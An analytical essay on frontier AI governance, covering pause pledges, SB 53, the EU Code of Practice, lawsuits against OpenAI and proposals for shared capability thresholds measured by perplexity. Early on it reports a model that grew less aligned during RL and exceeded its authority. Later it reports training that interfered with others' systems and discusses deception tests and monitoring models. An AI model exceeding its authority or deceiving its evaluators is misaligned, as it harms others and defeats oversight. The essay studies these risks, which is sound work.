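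The model was not one of those whose training OpenAI had paused a week earlier. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. That may be true, but both commercial and safety reasons supported the decision, so it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers loved but its safety staff distrusted.

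The cancellation shows that a company cannot reuse the previous model's safety case unchanged, because more training can make a model less aligned. It also came after training had ended, when OpenAI already had a model that exceeded its authority and only limits on internal access protected the company and others from it. A review during the RL run might have found the decline earlier, before as much training was wasted.

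OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through further RL and use it for later GPT-6 models. This is the retraining loop described earlier, so if OpenAI keeps some of its deception tests out of the retraining, passing them will be stronger evidence that the next model isn't deceptive.

### Promises to pause

In December 2025, METR found that eight of the twelve company policies it compared had conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment, and Cohere had neither. Meta's policy, one of the clearest, was to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk.

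Anthropic's earlier policy, one of the eight, pledged to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

There is a reasonable argument for requiring a company to pause only when it has a significant lead. If a careful company stops and a careless one goes on, the most capable models will come from the careless one. However, when two companies are level, which is when a pause is hardest to arrange, a rule like Anthropic's would require neither to stop, even if both thought their next model was dangerous.

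OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has a related clause that says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards more protective. These conditions limit how far standards could fall, but the least careful developer still influences the standards of the others.

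A small example shows the incentive. Suppose two companies each decide whether to pause. If only one continues, it gains 10 units and the other loses 10. Each company that continues also causes 6 units of expected harm to both. The table gives the result for the first company.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| First company pauses | 0 | −16 |
| First company continues | +4 | −12 |

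The first company does better by continuing, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both continue and end up at −12, although they would each get 0 if both paused. An enforceable common rule would solve this problem.

The numbers in this example are invented, and they would not lead us to expect the companies to pause alone, as they did in 2026. The companies may have feared lawsuits, lost customers or new laws, which the example leaves out. How far ahead or behind each company was may also have mattered. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic could hold back its next large models because it was ahead, and he suggested that it wait until the end of the year unless a rival caught up.

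### Legal duties before release

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law does not set these thresholds or require a developer to stop training when a model reaches one. Its main effect on training is to make developers' published promises enforceable.

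OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its compliance document for SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, "in some cases", internal use where a model might get around oversight. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI may approve continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high, OpenAI cannot deploy the model until it has reduced the risk, but the framework is less explicit about whether training has to stop.

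SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, so $1 million would have paid for less than two hours of it. A public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might harm it more than the fine would.

The EU's Code goes further on paper. Companies that sign it agree to proceed with development only if they judge a model's systemic risks to be acceptable. They also have to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, so they must describe the next level of danger before they have a model at that level and a commercial reason to understate it. But signing is voluntary, and the company makes the first judgement of what is acceptable.

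California and Florida have also taken OpenAI to court. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Florida's attorney general has asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until OpenAI has safeguards approved by a third party. If a court granted the order, OpenAI could no longer decide alone when to resume training. Mowshowitz doubts that all of Florida's claims belong together and does not know whether the lawsuit has merit.

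Part of the dispute is whether a company should have to guarantee, before it runs RL, that training will not interfere with other people's systems. Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, would require that guarantee. He thinks OpenAI instead assumes that its RL must happen and then tries to minimise incidents. Mowshowitz would accept some expected interference if the possible damage were well within OpenAI's ability to pay and OpenAI did pay. He considers the situation very different if the damage could be catastrophic.

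### Proposals for shared thresholds

Around 1 December 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Before crossing each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand, and that society should decide how far to go.

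Infocom reports that OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on how well people can monitor a model, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. This is a sensible place to start, since most of OpenAI's other safeguards depend on someone noticing a problem. Such criteria would also give companies a reason not to train models in ways that hide their reasoning.

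To decide when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI would use perplexity along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

The loss for each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity changes smoothly during pretraining, so a developer can often predict when a run will reach a given value.

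Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. One reason is that companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well overall, but one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,000. If the first has a perplexity of 4, the second has a perplexity of about 6.1. Companies could correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, but they would also have to agree on which text to test the models on.

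Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity does not capture gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. This is a serious weakness in a rule for RL runs. R1-Zero improved greatly on AIME during RL, but the perplexity of its base model stayed the same because the base model itself did not change. Perplexity could help decide whether to begin pretraining a larger model, but a regulator would need other tests to decide whether an RL run may continue.

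A perplexity threshold for safety reviews also reverses the usual incentive to report good scores, because a company could avoid a review by choosing difficult text and reporting a worse perplexity. OpenAI has published its models' scores over time, but they come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, notes that the proposal does not specify the threshold or how a company would pass the check. OpenAI also did not say who would enforce the limits or what role governments might have. A shared standard would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of being cautious, but only for the companies that followed it.

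Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation on the pace of frontier development a few hours before OpenAI's post appeared. A law could bind companies that would never join a voluntary scheme. But it would need a measure regulators could check, and one country's law would not by itself restrain developers elsewhere.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. It could choose common test texts and have someone other than the developer run the measurements. However, its founders would be three of the companies whose training it is meant to check.
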